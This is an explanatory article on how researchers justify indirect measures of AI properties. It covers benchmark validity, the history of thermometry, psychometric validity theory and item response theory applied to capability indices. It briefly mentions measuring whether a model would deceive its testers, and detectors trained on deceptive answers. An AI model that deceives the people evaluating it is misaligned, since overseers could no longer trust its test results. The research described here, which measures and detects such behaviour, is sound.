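# How researchers justify measures of AI properties that cannot be observed directly

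## Properties that cannot be observed, and the measures that stand in for them

Much research on artificial intelligence (AI) concerns properties that nobody can observe directly, such as how capable a system is, what its internal parts represent, and whether it would deceive the people who test it. Researchers instead measure something they can observe, such as the share of exam questions the system answers correctly, and then have to argue that this measurement is evidence about the property. Psychologists and physicists worked on such arguments long before there were AI systems to measure, and AI researchers have borrowed most of their tools from these fields.

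A developer that has just finished a language model may want to know how capable it is. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that the developer adjusts in training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts them until the model predicts text well. The *pretraining loss* measures how badly, on average, the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The next stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that the pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, even though models learn many skills in that stage, including solving science problems and writing code.

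The developer also has scores from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model gets a point for each short answer that exactly matches the correct one. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of "general capability" that rates a model higher if it does better on harder benchmarks.

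These measures can rank the same models differently. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, gives both the loss and a capability index for several models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index values were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 on loss (about 0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better) but worse on the index (137 against 149). Part of the reason is that the loss leaves out whatever o3 gained from reinforcement learning. But the developer cannot check either measure against the models' actual capability, which cannot be observed directly.

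Some properties of a language model cannot be observed directly, even though its developer has the whole model on disk. As the model reads a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the *internal activations*, and researchers can record every one of them exactly. But none of these numbers is identified as a measure of reasoning ability or intent to deceive. Researchers infer such properties from the activations, for example with a detector trained on honest and deceptive answers, or with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few learned features. The result is another indirect measure, which researchers need to justify as much as they would a test score.

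### Repeatable and still wrong

In psychology, a *construct* is a property that a theory defines and that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs and contrasts them with a person's height. A *proxy* is an observable quantity that researchers use in place of the construct. In a statistical model, the construct usually appears as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the scores they assume it produces. A *criterion* is an outcome that people accept as the truth, or as the thing that matters, and can use to check a proxy. For example, patient survival would be a criterion for a test meant to identify good surgeons.

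*Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. *Construct validity* is how well evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark for intelligence. If its validity is high, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if its validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Theorists disagree about exactly what makes a measure valid, but they agree that validity is different from reliability.

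Suppose four models sit the same 100-question mathematics test twice, and a researcher then gives them 100 newly written problems of the same kind.

| Model | Test, first run | Test, second run | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 91 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 79 | 75 |
| C | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 59 | 55 |

The two runs of the test correlate at 0.997, where 1 is the maximum, so the test is almost perfectly reliable. Scores on the test and the new problems correlate at 0.28. Model A ranks first in both runs of the test but third on the new problems because, in this example, the test questions had leaked into its training text and it had memorised many of the answers.

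One can write the score on a single run as

$$x = c + b + e$$

where $c$ is the score that the model's real ability would earn, $b$ is an error that comes back on every run, and $e$ is an error that changes from run to run. Averaging over $n$ runs shrinks the typical size of $e$ by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. It does nothing to $b$, which for model A is about 30 points if the new problems are a fair guide to $c$. A thousand more runs would fix A's score to within a few hundredths of a point, and the score would still be 30 points too high.

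Real benchmarks have their own versions of $b$. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that people sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results would not predict how it does with larger numbers. Another case is MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose scores AI companies used to report for each new model. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model that knew everything and answered honestly would still score only around 93%.

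Reliability is not automatic either, especially when people do the scoring. Bean and colleagues had experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and had a second reviewer repeat the work for a random sample of 46. Agreement between the reviewers, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

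What gives the invented test away is the last column of the table. Cover it up, and the rest looks excellent.

### Why no direct check is possible

The newly written problems are another test, and so a second proxy for mathematical ability. They are surely a better guide to it than leaked questions, but a researcher who says so is relying on a view of what mathematical ability is and what spoils a test of it. Scores on the new problems can serve as a criterion only for people who already accept them as one.

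In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang described the general form of this difficulty as the "problem of nomic measurement". Lecture notes on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, break it into steps. A scientist wants to measure a quantity X that nobody can observe, so the scientist infers it from something observable, Y. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), that converts values of Y into values of X. To discover or test f by experiment, the scientist would have to compare values of Y with values of X, which aren't available.

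A developer who uses a benchmark score to measure a capability faces the same problem. Appealing to theory does not obviously help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that nobody can apply a theory about temperature to actual objects before choosing a way to measure temperature, so using the theory to make that choice is circular.

### How physicists got past it with temperature

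Thermometers filled with different liquids can give different readings even when each is marked to read 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point. When a mercury thermometer marked this way reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. Anyone can now say which reading is closest to the truth, but nobody in the eighteenth century could, because they had no true temperature to compare the readings with.

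Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, tried to calculate a true temperature against which thermometers could be checked. He reasoned that a mixture of equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water must be halfway between the two in temperature, or 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale. In the results he published in 1772, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, and De Luc concluded that mercury was surely meant for making thermometers. But his calculation assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, and testing that assumption requires a trustworthy thermometer. John Dalton and René-Just Haüy, who relied on different theories of heat, both disputed De Luc's figures, with Dalton arguing that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc supposed and Haüy that they were colder.

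In 1821, Pierre-Simon Laplace made another attempt to justify a measure of temperature from theory. He started from assumptions about caloric, the fluid that many of his contemporaries thought heat consisted of, and derived that the volume of a gas at constant pressure is a true measure of temperature. Physicists eventually preferred gas thermometers, but they also gave up caloric, so Laplace's argument can hardly have justified that preference.

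The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault got further in the 1840s by setting aside the question of which thermometer was right. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he changed something that should not affect their readings. For mercury thermometers, he changed the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5, and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0. For air thermometers, he changed the density of the air inside, and two of them stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees.

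This test needs almost no theory of heat. It rests on the principle that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath differ by more than six degrees, at least one of them is wrong, whatever heat is. The test is therefore good for rejecting instruments but much weaker for accepting them, because instruments can agree and all be wrong in the same way. For example, if every reading $t$ were replaced by $t^2/100$, 0 and 100 would stay where they were and the air thermometers would still agree with each other far better than the mercury ones, but the intervals on the scale would be quite different.

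So Regnault did not show that air expands in proportion to temperature, a point made in the NYU notes on a later chapter. Gases also did not all behave alike, and near 320 degrees a thermometer filled with sulfuric acid gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees. Chang adds that the test might not have settled which thermometer to use, if several types had passed but disagreed with one another, or if none had passed. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo claims only that air thermometers behaved more consistently than the other types, and that scientists at some point had to use trained judgement to decide that the agreement was good enough to build on.

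Regnault even used a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. This circularity was a limited problem because the tubes held little air, mercury thermometers are inaccurate mainly at high temperatures, and any resulting error would have shown up as disagreement in the final readings. Chang calls the wider pattern *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect and use it to build a better one.

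An example from Fahrenheit, in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* notes on Chang's closing chapters, shows how such a circle can lead to the correct answer. Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids, but the vessel warms or cools the mixture unless it is already at the unknown temperature he wanted to measure. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating. Suppose the true answer is 60, the vessel starts at 50, and each reading is nine tenths the true answer plus one tenth the vessel's temperature. The first three readings are 59, 59.9 and 59.99. The method works because the physical properties of the vessel and liquids ensure that each round removes most of the remaining error, which may not happen in other circular measurements.

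Further support came from instruments that worked on different principles. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical thermocouple. All three kinds gave about −40°C, which would be a strange coincidence if they shared a single flaw. Then William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define an absolute temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a paper from the period, credits Thomson and James Joule with experiments showing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new scale. By then more than seventy-five years had passed since De Luc's mixtures.

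### What can take the place of a direct check

Some of these methods carry over easily to AI. Researchers can apply Regnault's test by rewording a test's questions or reshuffling the answer options and checking whether the scores change. They can also use instruments with overlapping ranges, so that one still works where another stops. On MMLU, the best score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, close to the ceiling set by the test's faulty questions, and researchers could no longer use it to tell strong models apart. Epoch AI's index deals with this by using models that have taken several benchmarks to compare how difficult those benchmarks are. However, fewer instruments may still work for the strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder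 to measure".

AI researchers do not yet have fixed points like ice and steam, which would be models whose capability everyone agrees on in advance. Even steam was hard to establish as a fixed point, since in 1776 the best thermometers gave readings for boiling water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, and the Royal Society appointed a committee. Benchmarks are also more alike than a thermocouple and an alcohol thermometer are. Most are sets of written questions with answers, many reuse older questions, and a leak into the training text can inflate scores on several at once, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the agreement Pouillet found.

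The principle of single value, that a property has one definite value in a given situation, is plausible for temperature. It is much less clear that a model has one definite amount of "capability", and the three Claude models with equal loss and unequal index values may match in one respect and differ in another. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference paper on medical questionnaires, makes a similar distinction between temperature, whose meaning can be standardised, and quality of life, whose meaning cannot. Some properties that AI researchers care about, such as harmlessness, look closer to quality of life.

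Without a direct check, researchers have to collect indirect evidence, and more than one kind of it. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, define validation as tying a measurement to explicit, observable criteria, in contrast to informal arguments that a proxy is reasonable. They add that no single check of a measure against theory establishes that it captures the construct, but that each further check narrows the set of plausible measures. The evidence that people offer for measures of AI properties is of five kinds:

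- Theory: an account of the construct explains why this particular measure should rise and fall with it.
- Statistical fit: a model with one or a few latent variables, such as those of item response theory, which relate success to ability and difficulty, reproduces the pattern of scores.
- Agreement with other measures: different tests of the same construct give similar results, and tests of other constructs give different ones.
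- Explanation and prediction: the measure accounts for results that nobody used in building it, such as performance on new tasks.
- Use in decisions: people who rely on the measure choose better than they would have without it.

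## Defining the property before measuring it

A theory can support a measure only if researchers have said what property they want to measure. Suppose a team writes 500 logic puzzles, gives them to a set of language models and claims that the scores measure reasoning. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what such a team would have to show. Some would ask how the scores relate to other measurements. Others would ask what people conclude from the scores and do with them. Still others would ask whether something in the models that deserves to be called reasoning produces the scores.

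### A place in a network

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discussed tests for which nobody has a fully acceptable criterion. They held that explaining what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and they called a connected system of such laws a *nomological network*. Some of the laws connect constructs with one another, and others connect constructs with things people can observe. Any of them may be statistical rather than exact. At least some must involve observations, because otherwise no result could count against the network.

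Their invented example is a test, X, that might measure proneness to anxiety. Students' scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Either anxiety or academic ambition would explain this. Further studies find that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although it should correlate with both if it measured ambition. No single result would be enough to choose between the two explanations, but together they fit anxiety and don't fit ambition.

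Cronbach and Meehl thought that validity comes in degrees, and that researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as something independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that takes some creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity. The true share would lie between 36% and 84%.

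On this account, the team with the puzzles has to write down which other scores should rise with the puzzle scores and which should not, then test those predictions. It also has to persuade its readers to accept the network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. People who disagree about whether reasoning includes noticing that a question has no answer would be in the same position.

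The network can start with very few connections. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Later they trusted the scale more than the teachers. If three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists looked for whatever was distorting the teachers' view.

### An interpretation and a use

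The American psychologist Samuel Messick treated validity as a question about how people interpret and use test scores, rather than about the test itself. In *Validity* (1987), he argued that all validity is construct validity and that it needs several lines of evidence to justify both the interpretation and the use of a score. He held that the consequences of testing count as well as the evidence. In 1989, he defined validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the "inferences and actions based on test scores". In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), he added that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can raise or lower it. Michael Kane later refined this approach, in which a researcher sets out the evidence and assumptions that lead from a score to a particular conclusion.

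The team would therefore have to say which conclusion it wants to draw. Suppose a model solves 80% of the puzzles. To conclude that it would solve about 80% of similar puzzles, the team needs only correct scoring and a representative sample. To conclude that the model reasons well, the team also needs a theory of reasoning. To conclude that the model is fit to check contracts, a law firm needs evidence of how it performs on contracts and of the consequences of mistakes. The same score can be valid evidence for the first conclusion but not for the other two.

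If validity is flexible enough to include every consequence of using a test, it is hard to say where anyone has established it. The account also gives little help with the theory of reasoning that the second conclusion requires. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need support from a nomological network.

### A property that exists and causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, contains an earlier version of the argument and a long critique of the alternatives.

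One idea Borsboom criticizes is that a construct can be defined by its relations to other things. If psychologists define intelligence as whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, the definition also fits things that are plainly not intelligence, possibly including years of schooling. Physicists may have laws strict enough to single out one quantity, but psychologists have only what Borsboom calls "nomological sketchwork". A description can also have a meaning without picking out anything real, and Borsboom thinks it makes no sense to say that a test measures an attitude while denying that attitudes exist.

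Borsboom also rejects the idea that a test measures a property because its scores correlate with that property. The loudness of thunder probably correlates perfectly with the brightness of lightning, because both depend on the strength of the discharge and how far away it is, but someone who records the thunder is still measuring sound. He also rejects the idea that usefulness makes a test valid. The Wechsler intelligence test comes in a big, heavy box that is useful for hitting people, but nobody thinks this affects whether the test measures intelligence.

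On this view, a test is either valid or not, and validation is the work of finding out which. The range from 36% to 84% in the creativity example therefore cannot represent degrees of validity. A noisy test can still be valid, because how well a test measures an attribute is a separate question from whether it measures that attribute at all.

The team with the puzzles would have to show that reasoning is a real attribute on which models differ, and that these differences cause the differences in score. Borsboom and colleagues would have the team study how reasoning affects the answers, rather than how the scores relate to other attributes. For example, the team could look for the parts of a model that carry out steps of inference, disable them, and see whether the puzzle scores fall while the model's recall of facts stays the same.

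The accounts can disagree about the same test. For example, the puzzle scores might correlate with everything the team predicted, but only because larger models have memorised more such puzzles. The test would then be an invalid measure of reasoning under the causal account, despite the correlations. It would be valid under the network account, unless the team had also predicted something that memorising would not produce, such as good results on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. A follower of Messick or Kane could accept the scores for choosing a model to solve familiar puzzles but reject them as evidence of reasoning.

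### A network for reasoning in language models

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben thinks AI researchers should follow Cronbach and Meehl. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, rather than just behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Defenders of the causal account could look for reasoning in a model's internal parts, but the successes Freiesleben cites concern narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. Defenders could also refuse to speak of capabilities in models at all. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because the vocabulary helps people describe and predict what models do.

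The argument for a network also rests on what people take a word like "reasoning" to imply. Someone who learns that a colleague reasons well expects them to cope with mathematics and complicated legal cases, and probably to have a good memory. People will expect the same of a model, and researchers can use a network to turn those expectations into testable predictions.

Freiesleben takes the network for the worked example from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, judging a syllogism or planning a search in several steps. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, which explains why people who do well on one broad capability tend to do well on the others.

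Researchers would first settle the network, then build a benchmark for each task, and only then compute a score for reasoning as a weighted average of the task scores:

$$R = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_k s_k$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_k$ are a model's scores on the $k$ tasks, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_k$ add up to 1. If a model scores 90 on sequences, 60 on syllogisms and 30 on planning, its reasoning score with equal weights is 60. On a benchmark with only sequences, it would have scored 90. Psychologists call it *construct underrepresentation* when a test leaves out relevant parts of the construct. Freiesleben thinks this is likely when researchers start by writing a benchmark for a complex capability, because they tend to use whatever data they can get.

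The average alone does not show that anyone has measured reasoning. Showing that requires the scores of many models to fit the relations the network predicts, and each of these predictions could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Two independently built benchmarks of sequence continuation agree | Models that do well on one do badly on the other |
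| Reasoning scores rise with working memory scores | The two are unrelated across models |
| Broad capabilities all tend to rise together | Some rise while others stay flat or fall |
| Reasoning scores are independent of emotional intelligence | The two rise together |
| Reasoning scores predict success at a job that needs reasoning, such as filling in tax forms | High scorers do no better than low scorers |

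The predicted link with working memory may already be in doubt, since some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The prediction is about the whole set of models, so one model with this gap would only be an exception, but a persistent pattern would count against the prediction.

The predicted independence from emotional intelligence looks even more fragile. In *Position*, a paper against giving human tests to AI models, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks may correlate only because larger models with more training data do better on all of them. That would produce a positive correlation where the network predicts none. The prediction also fits badly with the general factor if emotional intelligence is a broad capability, so researchers would have to decide beforehand whether it is one.

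Cronbach and Meehl list three possible reasons for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study tested the prediction poorly. The failure alone does not show which is correct, but Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first because benchmark design is still immature. Researchers may also revise the network, but this changes what they mean by "reasoning". Cronbach and Meehl require them to test the revised network on new data, which prevents a team from defending a benchmark just by redefining the property to fit its scores.

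#### Objections to the network

One objection is that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people, and nobody has shown that reasoning and working memory are related in language models as they are in people. Freiesleben accepts this and expects that the network for models may differ from the human one. Starting from the human network at least keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to the ordinary one. This seems reasonable, but the further the network for models moves from the human one, the less justified researchers are in using the ordinary word.

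The argument also assumes that psychologists have good nomological networks for AI researchers to use. The theory of cognitive abilities is among the best supported in psychology. But Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result. AI researchers who want to test models for morality may find much less to use than those testing cognitive abilities.

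Borsboom's objection, that relations may give a term a meaning without picking out anything real, is harder to answer. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are sparse because it is difficult to give the same people many tests, whereas researchers can easily run the same model on many benchmarks. If reasoning is a real cause of the scores, it should produce systematic correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least necessary. Even if there is no such cause, Freiesleben says, a good fit partly supports describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology.

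The reply shows that a failed network is informative, but it gives much less reason to think that a successful one has identified reasoning specifically. Adding benchmarks helps distinguish reasoning from a rival explanation only if the results could have been different under that explanation. A hundred benchmarks on which scores all improve with model size may therefore rule out very little. To separate size from reasoning, researchers need experiments in which the two would change scores in different directions.

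### What benchmark papers define

All this assumes that benchmark designers start by saying what they want to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed existing benchmarks to check how often that happens. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out off-topic papers to leave 522. After 29 experts checked those by hand, 445 remained. For each one, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was for, which tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its designers claimed.

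Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the property they wanted to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the property has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 180 papers had a widely accepted definition, about 165 had a contested one and nearly 100 had none. Reasoning was the most common target, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Alignment benchmarks, which test roughly whether a model behaves as people want, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness".

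Designers often chose questions for convenience. They relied entirely on easily obtained data in 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly in another 27.0%. In 55.2%, they at least partly used targeted sampling, which means mapping out the range of possible tasks and choosing deliberately from it. They drew any questions at random from such a range in only 17.1%. They reused material from existing benchmarks in 42.6%, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks consisted of complete real-world tasks.

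These figures describe what researchers wrote in conference papers, so they leave out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A benchmark with no stated definition may still measure something real. On Borsboom's account it doesn't need a definition to do so, since one can suspect that a test measures intelligence before anyone has worked out the laws of intelligence. But without a definition to compare the questions with, a reader can't tell whether a benchmark covers reasoning or only a part of it that is convenient to test.

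Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers. Designers should define the property they want to measure. If nobody agrees on a definition, they can at least say what doesn't count, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. They should measure only that property. If a test of reasoning depends on factual knowledge, they can test the knowledge separately and adjust the scores. The questions should represent the whole range of tasks, and designers who reuse older data should state its weaknesses. They should keep some questions secret in case the others leak into training text. They should also use statistics to compare models, study the models' errors, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the property.

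Bean and colleagues apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Its designers said what they were testing, wrote new questions and provided a calculator to reduce the effect of arithmetic errors. They also attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but did not measure the two separately. When later researchers wrote similar new problems, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the original problems had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but are less sure that it can be used to draw conclusions about logical reasoning in general.

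### Giving models tests written for people

Sühr and colleagues think that nobody should read a model's results on human tests as measurements of human traits, even though using tests that psychologists have already validated could save researchers much of this work. Companies have reported their models' results on university entrance exams, and researchers have given models intelligence tests and personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues compare this practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead.

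They argue that psychologists choose the questions in a personality test and work out its scoring from the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, which does not include language models. They also argue that the trait itself may not carry over to models. Psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and the differences that matter among models may be quite unlike these.

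The first part leads to a test that researchers can run. A common model of a questionnaire treats the answer to question $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the trait, $\alpha_i$ is the answer to expect when the trait is at zero, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the trait affects the answer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. *Measurement invariance* holds between two groups if members with the same value of $\xi$ have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Suppose that for people $\alpha_i$ is 3 and $\lambda_i$ is 0.8 on a question about extraversion, with $\xi$ in standard deviations from the human average. Someone who answers 3.8 then looks one standard deviation more extraverted than average. If $\alpha_i$ is 3.8 and $\lambda_i$ is 0 for language models, they will also average 3.8, but the answer carries no information about extraversion.

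Invariance can also fail between language models. Sühr and colleagues count 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. If further training on law raises a model's law score by ten percentage points, the model gets about 176 more law questions right. If its chemistry score falls by fifty points, it gets about 152 fewer chemistry questions right. Its overall score still rises, but it would be odd to say that the model had become more intelligent.

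Average scores on a questionnaire can look human for uninteresting reasons. Many personality questionnaires include reversed questions, so that agreeing with "I am reserved" lowers the score for extraversion. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scorer replaces an answer $a$ to a reversed question with $6 - a$. If half the questions are reversed, a model that gives the same answer every time gets

$$\frac{a + (6 - a)}{2} = 3$$

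whatever $a$ is. In one reference sample, people averaged between 2.89 and 3.66 on the different traits, so a model that agrees with everything would come out as an ordinary person. Earlier work by Sühr and colleagues found this pattern in models that developers had trained to follow instructions. Some of them agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers as much as the content of a question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment with moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores, by contrast, hardly changed over about four months of repeated testing, though they did change when the prompt assigned the model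 a different character. Familiar questionnaires may also lead models to reproduce answers from their training text, which would make the scores repeatable without making them measures of a trait.

Personality scores matter mainly because they should predict behaviour, and it is doubtful that they do so for models. Lin imagines a model that scores high on conscientiousness but is no more careful in its work. The strongest evidence concerns attitudes rather than personality. According to Sühr and colleagues, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' scores on questionnaires for sexism, racism and morality predicted their ranking on related tasks. The correlations were too poor to support using the questionnaires on models.

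Poor correlations of this kind can have more than one cause. A model might have a stable tendency that a noisy questionnaire mostly misses. The observed correlation between a questionnaire and any behaviour cannot exceed the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 limits the correlation to $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$. Alternatively, the model might have no such tendency, in which case better questions would not help.

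Lin suggests looking for computational counterparts of human traits, which would play the same role in a theory but allow for a different mechanism. Sühr and colleagues would go further and define new constructs from the ways models actually differ. They add that a claim about a familiar human trait such as intelligence needs support from the network established for humans, a position close to Freiesleben's.

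Whichever constructs researchers choose, they must estimate the relations between them from a set of models, and it is not obvious which models to include. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals. A correlation across that list may mostly reflect which originals developers modified most often.

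## Fitting a latent-variable model to benchmark scores

Benchmark scores for many language models form a table with one row per model, one column per benchmark and many empty cells. To condense this table into one capability estimate per model, researchers must make an assumption about how capability produces scores. They can then check the statistical fit, which is how closely the assumed relation reproduces the scores in the table.

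### From scores to a capability

The simplest assumption is a *one-factor model*, which has the same form as the questionnaire equation in the previous section:

$$x_{mb} = \mu_b + \lambda_b f_m + e_{mb}$$

Here $x_{mb}$ is the score of language model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $\mu_b$ is the average score on that benchmark, $f_m$ is the model's capability and $e_{mb}$ is the remainder. The *loading* $\lambda_b$ is how much the score rises when capability rises by one unit.

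Although $f_m$ cannot be observed, the assumption has an observable consequence. If scores and capability are both in standard deviations, the correlation between any two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose three benchmarks correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all three correlations (for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). This match hardly tests the assumption, because there are three loadings to fit three correlations. A fourth benchmark would add three correlations but only one loading, so the one-factor model could fail to fit. Once the loadings are estimated, a researcher can estimate each AI model's capability as a weighted sum of its scores, with the most weight on the benchmark whose loading is 0.9.

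A straight line also cannot be right near the ends of the scale. A model that already scores 95% has no room to gain ten points, however much its capability improves. Item response theory (IRT) therefore uses an S-shaped curve. In its *two-parameter logistic model*,

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and $\alpha$ is its *discrimination*, the steepness of the curve. (In the questionnaire equation, $\alpha$ had a different meaning.) A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Psychologists use the formula for the chance of answering a single question correctly, but if all the questions in a benchmark are equally difficult, it also gives the expected share of correct answers.

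Solving for capability gives

$$C - D = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a score of 88% puts a model about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$. A score of 27% puts a model about 1 unit below it, so the two models differ by 3 units. If $\alpha$ were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

Researchers can also use the formula to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 throughout and a researcher sets the difficulty of an easy benchmark to 0.

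| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | not taken | −1 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | not taken | 73% | 4 |

Model Y took both benchmarks. Its capability is 2, which is 1 unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty must be 3. Z is 1 unit above the hard benchmark, so its capability is 4, which is 5 units more than X's. Based on these estimates, the empty cells should be about 98% for Z on the easy benchmark and about 2% for X on the hard one.

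Multiple-choice questions need a correction, because a model that guesses among four options will average 25%. The *three-parameter* version of the formula adds a floor $c$:

$$\text{score} = c + (1 - c)\,\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$$

With $c = 0.25$, a score of 27% is barely better than guessing, so it places a model 3.6 units below the benchmark's difficulty instead of 1 unit below. A score of 88% places a model 1.7 units above it. The gap between the two models in the first example would then be 5.3 units rather than 3, although neither score has changed.

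### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the two-parameter formula to real benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score.

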